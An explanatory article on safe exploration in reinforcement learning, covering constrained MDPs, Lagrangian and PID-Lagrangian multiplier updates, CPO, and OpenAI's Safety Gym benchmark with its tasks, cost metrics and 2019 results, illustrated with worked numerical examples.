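# Safe exploration benchmarks after Safety Gym: Safety-Gymnasium, safe-control-gym and OmniSafe

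## Safe exploration and constrained reinforcement learning

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing harm in the process. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for its actions, and changes its behaviour to score higher. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks for measuring progress on the problem. Researchers have since built several other suites, some of which extend its design.

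### Learning by trial and error

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates accidents in machine learning with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which is also a useful example for explaining the basic terms. At every time step, the robot reads its sensors and sends a command, called the action, to its wheels and mop. It then receives a reward, which might be 1 for each mess it has just removed and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. In current systems, it is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over many episodes.

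*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between two phases. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and an update then makes the actions that led to high return more probable and the others less so. The robot can therefore learn only about actions it has tried, so it has to keep trying some whose results it cannot predict. Many methods pick a share of the actions at random.

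Trial and error is harmless in a video game, where a bad choice loses some points and the game restarts, but a physical robot can't undo its mistakes by restarting. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but might push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A robot that learns from reward alone has to do this to learn that it is a bad idea. They also point out that more sophisticated exploration may be more dangerous than random actions, because a robot that follows a bad plan consistently gets further with it.

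In 2016, engineers mostly prevented dangerous exploration with hand-coded safeguards. A learning helicopter, for instance, might have a fixed routine that overrides the policy and climbs whenever the aircraft gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this approach was sound when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but unworkable for something like a power grid, which can fail in very many ways. They proposed, among other experiments, a set of toy environments with varied pitfalls that would catch a careless agent but that a clever one could foresee.

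Most training takes place in simulators, where nothing real can break. Ray, Achiam and Amodei acknowledged this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, but argued that training would move into the real world because good simulators are hard to build for very complex systems and for anything that involves people. Much of the practical importance of safe exploration depends on whether that forecast is right.

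### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard formal description of a task like the robot's. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more costs, which are signals separate from the reward that mark unsafe events, and sets a limit on each. For the cleaning robot, the cost could be 1 at every step in which the wet mop is within a hand's width of a socket, and 0 at every other step.

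Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected cost per episode, and d for the cost limit. The problem is then:

**maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.**

When each step has a cost of 0 or 1 and later steps are not discounted, a limit of d = 25 allows the robot to spend an average of up to 25 steps per episode in danger. Theoretical papers usually discount later rewards and costs by a factor slightly below 1 at each step, but Ray and colleagues used plain sums in their experiments. Linear programming finds the best policy exactly for small problems with known probabilities. A robot with continuous joint angles and a neural network policy is far too complex for this approach, so researchers have developed many approximate methods that need to be compared.

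Ray and colleagues proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safe exploration. They gave two reasons. In engineering practice, making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, which can be written as a constraint. Also, reducing cost below a certain level generally doesn't make a system usefully safer, and a constraint can set that level directly as a limit.

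One objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function. A designer who forgets the sockets when writing the reward may forget them again when writing the cost, in which case constraints only move the problem from one function to the other. Ray and colleagues answered that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They conjectured that a learned cost should carry over between tasks better than a learned reward, because a prohibition such as not striking a person stays valid whatever the robot is building. The Safety Gym tasks do not test this conjecture, because their designers wrote the costs by hand.

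### What goes wrong with a fixed penalty

A designer could instead keep a single score and deduct something for each unsafe step. Suppose the cleaning robot has three possible behaviours. It can work fast and remove 100 messes at a cost of 60, work carefully and remove 70 at a cost of 20, or stand still and remove none at no cost. The cost limit is 25, so the designer wants the robot to work carefully. The table gives the score of each behaviour, return minus weight times cost, for three weights.

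| Weight on cost | Fast | Careful | Standing still | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 60 | 0 | Fast |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 0 | Careful |
| 5 | −200 | −30 | 0 | Standing still |

Any weight between 0.75 and 3.5 gives the intended result, but the designer cannot derive this range from the safety requirement, because it depends on the returns and costs of behaviours that the robot has not learned yet. The range also shifts if the designer changes the reward. At two points per mess it runs from 1.5 to 7, although 25 unsafe steps are as dangerous as before. Even a weight inside the range can fail. Under a weight of 1, a robot early in training that removes 10 messes at a cost of 40 scores −30, and the quickest way to improve that score is to stop moving.

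Both failures occur in experiments. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. The robot incurred very large costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots with a limit of 25 per cent on average motor torque. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, a penalty weight of 0.00001 left torque at 40.8 per cent. A weight of 0.1 cut torque to about 14 per cent, but reward fell to −0.4, compared with 2,989.5 without a penalty. The same weight worked quite well on another robot, Ant, where torque fell to 16.6 per cent and reward fell only from 1,313 to 1,012. Tessler and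 colleagues tried only two weights between zero and 100, so a finer search might well have found a good value for HalfCheetah. But that search would require more training runs for each robot and task, and on physical robots each failed run can cause damage.

### The Lagrangian method

A Lagrangian method lets the training procedure find the weight. It starts from a function of two arguments, the policy π and a weight λ (the multiplier), which must not be negative:

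**L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d).**

The constrained problem is equivalent to choosing π to maximise the smallest value of L over all λ ≥ 0. If a policy is under its cost limit, the bracket is negative, so any positive λ raises L and the minimum is at λ = 0, where L equals the return. If a policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, so L falls to minus infinity as λ grows. Maximising over policies therefore selects the one with the highest return among those that keep within the limit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the same argument with the signs reversed.

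No program can train against a penalty that jumps between zero and infinity, so in practice both arguments move in small steps. The policy climbs the gradient of L, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward r − λc, where r and c are the reward and the cost of a single step. The multiplier descends the gradient of L. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d), and with a step size η the update, in the form that OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives, is:

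**new λ = max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d)).**

*Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the SafePO library of these algorithms, gives a cost limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. Suppose the first batch of episodes has an average cost of 60, which is 35 over the limit. The multiplier then rises by 0.035 × 35 = 1.225, from 0.001 to 1.226. Before the update, an unsafe step reduced the robot's reward by a negligible thousandth of a point. Afterwards, it takes away more than the reward for one mess. Fast work now scores about 26 and careful work about 45, so the next policy updates favour careful work.

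SafePO adjusts more gradually than this. It passes the gradient through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so the first step would be close to 0.035 whatever the size of the excess. It also divides the adjusted learning signal by 1 + λ, so the policy updates do not grow with the multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.226, the reward counts for 45 per cent of the signal and the cost for 55 per cent.

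If the plain updates continue, the multiplier λ does not settle. Careful work has a cost of 20, which is 5 under the limit, so λ drops by 0.175 each round. After three rounds it is at 0.701, below the 0.75 threshold under which fast work is again the better choice for the robot. If the robot switches to fast work at once, the cost returns to 60, λ rises to 1.926, and seven careful rounds follow before the robot switches again. Real policies change gradually and the swings are less regular, but *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats overshoot and oscillation as inherent in this way of learning and redesigns the update to damp them.

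The method's starting multiplier and step size still need tuning. According to OmniSafe, large values can leave the agent with little reward, and small ones can leave it over the limit. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found little evidence in the literature on how robust the automatic updates are. The method lets the designer state the safety requirement directly, as a limit of 25 unsafe steps, instead of choosing the relative weight of messes and sockets. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still sets out the same constrained problem and alternating updates.

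Two other families of methods are alternatives to it. Trust-region methods, such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), allow only small policy changes and choose each one so that the estimated cost stays within the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as bounding the worst violation at each update. Shields, also called safety filters, check every action before the robot carries it out and replace any that would break a safety condition, much as the helicopter's climbing routine does.

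### Constraints on average and hard constraints

The limit in a CMDP applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it while exceeding it in some episodes. Consider a cleaning robot that works fast in one episode out of eight, chosen at random, and carefully in the other seven. Its average cost is exactly 25 and its average return is 73.75. A robot that is always careful has an average return of only 70, so the mixed policy is the better solution to the CMDP, even though each fast episode contains 60 unsafe steps. This may be acceptable when the cost is wear on a motor, but not when a car has to stay in its lane. Sootla and colleagues use the car example, along with the landing of a plane, to argue for constraints that hold with probability one.

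A hard constraint is a condition that must hold at every step. Sootla and colleagues give each episode a cost budget that it may never exceed. Because costs cannot be negative, this is the same as requiring the running total to stay within the budget at each step. With a budget of zero, no unsafe step may occur. They also note that in the usual setup the policy observes only the current state, not the cost already incurred, so a robot that has used up its budget behaves just like one that has used none of it. To fix this, they add the remaining budget to what the policy observes.

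Intermediate forms include chance constraints, which limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, and constraints on conditional value at risk, which limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. The second kind would catch the robot that is reckless in one episode out of eight. The basic Lagrangian method gives no protection of this kind. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes Lagrangian relaxation as turning a hard constraint into a soft one, where a violation only adds a penalty that enough return can outweigh.

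### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

Constrained problems also differ in when the constraint must hold. OmniSafe's *Introduction* defines safe reinforcement learning as respecting constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which covers two problems. The first requires only the final policy to satisfy C(π) ≤ d. The second, which Stooke and colleagues write out separately, requires every policy during training to satisfy it too, starting with the untrained network. The first is enough if all the training happens in a simulator, but a robot that learns in an office needs the second.

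For the basic Lagrangian method, the theory covers only the safety of the final policy, not safety during training. The multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened, and the convergence proof of Tessler and colleagues requires it to change more slowly than the policy, so training may pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, the Lagrangian baseline kept a four-legged robot roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks with a point-shaped robot, they tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, and the robot stayed within the limit but earned much less return.

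A score taken from the finished policy misses any spike in cost during training. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the cost rate alongside the final episodic cost. The cost rate is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps.

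## Safety Gym in 2019: tasks, measures and first results

OpenAI released Safety Gym on 21 November 2019, along with code for the algorithms its developers had tried on it. Until then, papers on safe exploration had used different environments and evaluation procedures. Ray and colleagues argued that this made it hard to compare methods and identify the most promising ones. Safety Gym consists of a tool for building environments and a fixed suite of 27 environments.

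Both run on the MuJoCo physics simulator and use the interface of OpenAI Gym, an older collection of reinforcement learning tasks. At each step, a Gym environment returns an observation, a reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and a field for extra information, which is where Safety Gym puts the cost. A training program written for Gym can therefore run in Safety Gym unchanged, but it ignores the cost until somebody modifies it to read that field. OpenAI did not maintain the suite for long. By early 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, its instructions described the code as an archive with no updates expected.

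### Robots, tasks and unsafe elements

In every environment, one of three robots has to cross a cluttered floor to do a job. Point moves in a flat plane and has two controls, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so it has to coordinate both motors even to drive straight. Doggo is a four-legged robot with twelve controls, two at each hip and one at each knee. Its designers shaped it so that random actions should keep it upright and move it around a little.

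Safety Gym has three tasks. In Goal, the robot moves to a marked circle. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it pushes a box into a marked circle. After each success, the environment picks a new target and leaves everything else where it is, so a fast robot can succeed many times in one episode. The robot earns a bonus for each success and smaller rewards for progress towards the next one.

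Five kinds of element can make an environment unsafe.

| Element | What it is | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor with no physical effect | Entering it |
| Vase | A small block that stands for a fragile object | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | Any button other than the current target | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | A moving object | Touching it |

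Ray and colleagues based these elements on practical safety problems in robotics, but did not intend them as exact simulations. The elements are difficult in different ways. For example, a robot can plan a route around a pillar, but it has to keep out of a gremlin's path, and a button it must avoid now may be its next target.

Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. Researchers can use the nine unconstrained environments at level 0 to check that a robot can learn the task at all, and the 18 constrained ones at levels 1 and 2 to measure progress on safety.

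The layout changes at random at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues thought many earlier benchmarks, including the Atari games, required little or no generalisation, and they wanted to prevent a robot from scoring well by memorising one route. They did not reserve any layouts for testing, although users can do so with the building tool.

The environments report a cost for each kind of unsafe element and a combined cost, but they do not set a cost limit. Ray and colleagues left that choice to the system designer. The familiar limit of 25 comes from their own experiments.

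### One episode of PointGoal1

PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. The level contains a goal, eight hazards and one vase at random positions in a square three units wide, according to the *Goal* documentation page of Safety-Gymnasium, a later suite that took over the task.

The robot has sensors for its acceleration, velocity, rotation and magnetic heading. It also has three rings of simulated lidar, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. Each ring divides the surroundings into 16 sectors and shows how close the nearest object of its kind is in each sector. The simulator calculates these readings directly from the objects' positions, so they are cleaner than readings from a real lidar.

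Safety Gym defines reward and cost in *engine.py*, its main source file. By default, the reward at each step is the distance the robot has moved closer to the goal, plus 1 on arrival. Moving away from the goal subtracts the distance retreated, so the distance rewards for reaching a given goal add up to about the same total whichever route the robot takes.

At this level, the cost is 1 for every step the robot spends inside a hazard and 0 for every other step. Hitting the vase adds no cost. Entering a hazard doesn't slow the robot down or end the episode. The program checks that the cost is zero at the start, so the robot always begins outside the hazards.

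Suppose the goal is two units away and a hazard lies on the straight line to it. Driving straight takes 60 steps, 15 of them inside the hazard, while going around takes 80 steps and incurs no cost. The robot earns a little under 3 points either way, but crossing the hazard saves time. At these speeds, it could reach about 16 goals in an episode of 1,000 steps by always driving straight, but only about 12 by always taking a detour. If five of the straight routes cross a hazard for 15 steps each, the episodic cost is 75, three times the limit of 25. The robot could make one such crossing per episode and stay within the limit.

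Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, in a somewhat larger square, and the vases now incur costs too.

### The three measures

Ray and colleagues recorded the mean return, the mean episodic cost and the cost rate throughout each training run. The mean return is the sum of rewards in an episode, averaged over episodes. The mean episodic cost is the same average for costs, and the limit applies to it. The cost rate is the total cost so far divided by the number of steps so far, so it includes costs from early in training, when the robot is still unskilled.

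Earlier papers had no agreed way of measuring safety during training. Some compared cost curves by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes, and others counted how often the robot entered a bad state. Ray and colleagues favoured the second approach, but called their choice of the cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They argued that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened, and that the rate is more intuitive than total cost and can be used to compare runs of different lengths. It also includes costs below the limit, rather than only the excess over it, because equal sums of cost usually correspond to equal amounts of risk whether or not they fall below a threshold.

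The last reason is that the cost rate is easy to relate to the limit. If T is the average length of an episode and d is the cost limit, the average episode during training was within the limit when:

**cost rate × T ≤ d.**

A cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode is equivalent to a cost rate of 0.025. At this rate, a run of 10 million steps contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the cost rate cannot distinguish a steady run from an unstable one. A robot with a cost of 25 in every episode has a cost rate of 0.025, and so does a robot that swings between 0 and 50, although the second is clearly less desirable. They also noted that a very long run can average away early harm. For example, a robot might have a cost of 100 in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 15 in every episode after that. Its cost rate would be 0.0575 after 2,000 episodes, more than twice the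 threshold, but would fall to 0.0235 after 10,000 episodes, which is under the threshold.

### Ranking and normalisation

Under the ranking rule, any policy that exceeds the cost limit ranks below every policy that keeps within it, whatever their returns. A robot with a cost of 26 and a return of 30 ranks below one that never moves and earns nothing. If two policies are within the limit and have had equal amounts of training, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, neither ranks higher.

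Comparing algorithms over 18 environments requires a common scale, because a typical return on Push is much smaller than one on Goal. Ray and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization) as the reference. PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and they trained it on the reward alone, so it ignored the costs. For a policy π with return R(π), episodic cost C(π) and cost rate ρ(π), the three normalised scores are:

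**normalised return = R(π) / R(PPO)**

**normalised violation = max(0, C(π) − d) / max(ε, C(PPO) − d)**

**normalised cost rate = ρ(π) / ρ(PPO)**

The constant ε, one millionth, prevents division by zero or a negative number when PPO itself is within the limit. If PPO has a cost of 75 under a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 30 has a violation of 5/50, or 0.1. Any policy with a cost of 25 or less has a violation of 0. Because violations cannot be negative, a very safe result in one environment does not offset an unsafe one in another when the scores are averaged. A method whose cost fluctuates around the limit will also have a slightly positive average violation, so Ray and colleagues accepted violations "within noise of zero".

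### The first results

The experiments compared five algorithms. PPO and its forerunner TRPO (trust region policy optimization) were unconstrained. Two others were Lagrangian versions of these, and the fifth was CPO, a constrained form of TRPO.

The cost limit was 25 throughout, and every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so a robot could spend 2.5 per cent of its time in unsafe states. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, with policy updates every 30,000 steps (about 330 rounds). Doggo trained for 100 million steps, with updates every 60,000 (about 1,700 rounds). Ray and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and tuned the settings by hand. They warned that the results might not show any algorithm at its best.

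The table gives the normalised scores at the end of training, averaged over the 18 constrained environments.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Both Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit and cut the cost rate to about a quarter of PPO's, but lost two thirds to three quarters of the return. Neither ranks above the other under the ranking rule, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate. With three seeds per environment, the small difference in cost rate may well be noise. CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40 per cent of the excess cost, so it ranks below both.

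The Lagrangian methods earned 13 to 15 per cent of PPO's return at level 2, compared with 35 to 51 per cent at level 1. The same violation score represents more unsafe steps at level 2, because the score divides by PPO's excess cost, and PPO's cost is much higher in the denser environments. CPO's lower violation score at level 2 (0.428, compared with 0.757 at level 1) therefore does not mean that it was safer there.

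The overall averages also conceal large differences between the robots. These are the normalised returns for each:

| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.436 | 1.158 | 0.688 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |

TRPO-Lagrangian had a much higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on the Point robot, partly because TRPO's return was already 44 per cent higher than PPO's without any constraint. TRPO-Lagrangian kept about 39 per cent of TRPO's return, close to the 35 per cent of PPO's return that PPO-Lagrangian kept.

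On Doggo, the Lagrangian methods earned almost no return. Their violations were about 0.02, so they still ranked above CPO, whose violation of 1.065 was larger than PPO's, but a robot that hardly moved would get similar scores. PPO and TRPO learned to walk and earned high returns when they could ignore the cost, and the Lagrangian methods avoided hazards on Point with a reasonable return. Ray and colleagues concluded that the algorithms they tested struggle to learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time, and that safe walking would need further research. In *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the suite, OpenAI acknowledged that the hardest environments might be too challenging for the techniques of the time.

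### Why CPO's failure was a surprise

CPO was designed to keep every policy near its constraint limit during training. Achiam, the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, also helped develop Safety Gym. In that paper's experiments, CPO enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method, but in the Safety Gym experiments it enforced them less well than Lagrangian methods did.

CPO's weak point is how it predicts costs. Before each update, it has to predict the cost of a new policy that the robot has not yet run. It takes the states that the current policy visited and estimates how the cost would change if the robot chose the new policy's actions in those states. This estimate, called the surrogate, ignores that different actions lead to different states. The omission matters little if the two policies are almost the same, so CPO also limits the size of each update.

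Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far the new policy can exceed the limit if the update solves this problem exactly:

**C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².**

Here δ is the maximum size of an update, γ is the discount factor applied to later costs, and C and d are discounted too. ε, which is unrelated to the constant in the violation score, is the largest expected change in long-run cost, over all states, from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε, so an ε of 0.05 would allow an excess of 70. The theorem therefore allows large violations, and confidence in CPO came mainly from its success in earlier experiments.

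In his 2021 thesis, Achiam traced CPO's failure to its surrogate, an estimate of the cost. The algorithm had kept this estimate within the limit, as intended, but the actual cost was higher. He and his co-authors inferred that Safety Gym was harder than the environments where CPO had succeeded. The 2019 version of CPO also omitted a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version had used to adjust the cost, but the experiments do not show how much this contributed.

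The Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, but they mostly kept to the limit. This is plausibly because the multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit, so it eventually makes up for a persistent error in the estimates. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at each update, so it doesn't accumulate such a correction.

### Two predictions

One of two predictions Ray and colleagues made was that training would move from simulators into the real world. They expected this even though they acknowledged that sim-to-real transfer, in which a controller learns in simulation and then runs on a physical robot, might partly make up for inaccurate simulators. OpenAI gave the example of a factory robot arm that might begin its training by flailing at random. A barrier would be enough to protect workers from the arm, but not every system can be fenced off.

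Ray and colleagues also predicted that standard model-free methods would be "fundamentally limited" in how much harm they could avoid during training, because they "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them." Model-free methods learn a policy directly from experience, without learning to predict what the environment will do. The claim covered only methods without a replay buffer, a store of past experience that an algorithm can learn from repeatedly.

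The reason is that algorithms such as PPO discard each batch of episodes after updating the policy. A Point robot exactly at the limit has 25 unsafe steps in each of the 30 episodes in a batch, so each update can draw on 750 examples of what to avoid. If the robot became perfectly safe, the next batch would contain no such examples. Nothing would then counteract a gradual drift back towards the shorter routes through the hazards until the robot entered a hazard again.

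All five algorithms in the 2019 experiments belong to this type. If the prediction is right, none of them could achieve OpenAI's stated aim when it announced the suite, a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended research on methods with a memory of past experience, and on model-based methods, which learn to predict the results of actions and can reject a dangerous one before trying it. They expected large and consistent improvements on Safety Gym to need new insights. They defined an improvement as one that both raised the return and lowered the cost rate, while keeping the final policy within its cost limit.

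## How Lagrangian methods changed after Safety Gym, 2020 to 2022

CPO scored poorly on Safety Gym in 2019. Achiam, one of CPO's inventors, writes in his thesis that the benchmark exposed the method's limits and inspired him to try a different direction. In July 2020 he, Stooke and Abbeel published an improvement to the plain Lagrangian method that mainly changes the rule for adjusting the multiplier. Other researchers tried to repair CPO's policy update, and a group at Huawei dropped the multiplier and built the cost limit into the environment.

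### Why the multiplier overshoots

In the basic method, each update adds a fraction of the latest excess cost to the multiplier, so the multiplier is a running total of past violations. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as integral control, which tends to react late. The total is still small when the cost first crosses its limit, and it keeps growing as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast.

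As a simplified example of the effect, suppose the cost limit is 25 and the robot's cost has just reached it, with the multiplier λ still at zero. The cost changes by 5 × (1 − λ) per update. Without a penalty, it rises by 5 as the robot learns to work faster. It holds steady when λ is 1 and falls when λ is higher. The step size for the multiplier is 0.01.

| Update | Cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
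| 0 | 25.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 42.6 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 47.5 | 1.11 |
| 11 | 39.1 | 1.85 |
| 14 | 25.1 | 2.00 |
| 18 | 7.5 | 1.54 |
| 21 | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 0.15 |
| 28 | 24.8 | 0.00 |

The cost peaks at update 7, but the multiplier keeps rising until update 14. By then the cost is back at the limit, but the multiplier, now at 2, is still pushing it down as fast as it originally rose. The robot becomes far more cautious than necessary, the multiplier falls, and the cycle starts again at update 28. The average cost over the cycle is almost exactly 25, although the robot was over its limit half the time. Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier when they trained the four-legged Doggo robot on a Safety Gym button task.

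Swings in real training can die out. Stooke and colleagues built on an analysis from 1988 by Platt and Barr, who showed that the two updates together behave like a weight on a spring. Write x for the policy's parameters, f(x) for the negative of the return, v(x) for the excess cost and α for the multiplier's step size. In continuous time, the parameters then obey:

**ẍ + A ẋ + α v(x) ∇v(x) = 0, where A = ∇²f(x) + λ ∇²v(x).**

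The last term is the spring, which pulls the cost back towards its limit. The matrix A acts as friction. If A is positive definite, it slows movement in every direction, so the swings fade and the parameters settle at a point that satisfies the constraint. But A depends on the curvature of the return and the cost with respect to the parameters, which the designer can't control. In the example above, the return and the cost are both linear, so there is no friction and the swings never fade.

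### The PID-controlled multiplier

Stooke and colleagues replaced integral control with PID control (proportional, integral and derivative), one of the most widely used techniques in control engineering. Let C be the latest measured cost and d the limit. The rule uses three quantities: the current excess E = C − d, the running total S = max(0, previous S + E), and the latest rise D = max(0, C − previous C). The multiplier is then:

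**λ = max(0, K_P E + K_I S + K_D D).**

K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed numbers called gains. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess and becomes zero once the cost is back at the limit. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even below the limit, so it can act before a violation. It is zero when the cost is falling. The integral term is the old running total, which is still needed because the other two terms are zero when the cost stays at its limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the basic method.

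The SafePO library later used gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 for the proportional, integral and derivative terms. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 40 to 60, and the running total of the excess was 50. The excess is now 35, the new total is 85 and the rise is 20, so the multiplier is 3.5 + 0.85 + 0.2 = 4.55. If the next batch of episodes has a cost of 20, the excess is −5, the total falls to 80 and the derivative term is zero, so the multiplier drops to −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. With the integral term alone, it would have fallen only from 0.85 to 0.80.

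In the simplified example, these gains remove the oscillation. The cost peaks at 32.9 after four updates instead of 47.5 after seven, then falls back towards the limit, reaching 27.9 at update 14 and 25.5 at update 28. The oscillation disappears because the proportional term adds β ∇v ∇vᵀ to the friction matrix in the spring equation, where β is the term's strength, and this addition never reduces friction in any direction.

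A multiplier that jumps from 4.55 to 0.3 also responds to noise in the measured cost. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages and calculated the rise in cost over 15 updates rather than one.

They tested the method on four Safety Gym environments covering every robot: PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50 each, and DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200. The basic method oscillated or overshot in most of the environments they tried. Increasing K_I reduced and eventually removed the oscillations, but it lowered the return. On DoggoButton1, a K_I of 0.1 made the multiplier swing between extremes, so the robot made little progress. With a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1, the cost on DoggoGoal2 was steady for K_I above 0.0001, and the return stayed high for K_I below 0.1. Adding the derivative term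 removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1.

Stooke and colleagues measured safety during training by summing the cost above the limit over all updates. By this measure, the proportional term improved results in all four environments across most of the range of K_I. On DoggoGoal2, it gave combinations of high return and low excess cost that the basic method did not reach at any setting. They described the results as a new state of the art for Safety Gym. The comparison with their own baseline is convincing because both methods used the same network and training procedure, with four runs per setting. The results are harder to compare with the 2019 scores because the network was larger and had a memory, three of the four cost limits were higher than 25, and the measure counts only cost above the limit, unlike the cost rate.

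The paper also makes the method less sensitive to the scale of the reward. Each update multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so a Lagrange multiplier of 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence. With this change, training on PointGoal1 was almost identical whether the rewards were ten times larger or ten times smaller.

Later evidence on PID control is mixed. Sootla and colleagues found that it made training more stable on their tasks, but its final performance was about the same as the basic method's, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats oscillation as an unsolved problem. It uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates and compensates for everything that pushes the cost off target. The basic and PID rules are formally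 special cases of this controller. The method was tested only in simulation.

### How CPO chooses an update

CPO solves a new constrained problem at each update, as Achiam and colleagues describe:

1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. From these, the program estimates the excess cost c, the gradient g of the return, the gradient b of the cost, and a matrix H that measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the robot's choice of actions.
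2. The program looks for the parameter change x that promises the highest return within the cost limit and a maximum update size δ:

**maximise g·x, subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.**

3. With a single cost, this problem has an exact solution, x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/μ. The numbers ν and μ are multipliers for the cost limit and the update size. Inverting H is too expensive for a large network, so the program approximates the result.
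4. If no permitted change satisfies the estimated cost limit, the program ignores the return and takes the largest permitted step that reduces the cost.
5. The program checks the proposed step against its estimates and shortens the step until it passes.

In a simple example, a policy has two parameters. The return rises by 3 for each unit of the first and by 4 for each unit of the second, while the cost rises by 10 for each unit of the second. The current cost is 22, the limit is 25, and the step can be at most one unit long (H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.5). TRPO, which ignores the cost, would take the step (0.6, 0.8), which adds 5 to the return but raises the cost to 30. CPO can raise the second parameter by only 0.3, so it uses the rest of the step on the first and moves by (0.95, 0.3). The return rises by about 4.1 and the cost reaches exactly 25. This step points in the same direction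 as ordinary training on the return minus 0.31 times the cost, so CPO has in effect calculated a multiplier of 0.31 for this one update.

All of these figures are predictions, and each approximation behind them can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that guarantees the constraint is met, given a safe starting policy and exact estimates. That update penalizes every departure from the current policy, which makes the steps very small when the discount factor is close to 1, so they replaced the penalty with the fixed maximum step size δ. The practical version also treats the cost as linear and ignores that new actions lead to new states.

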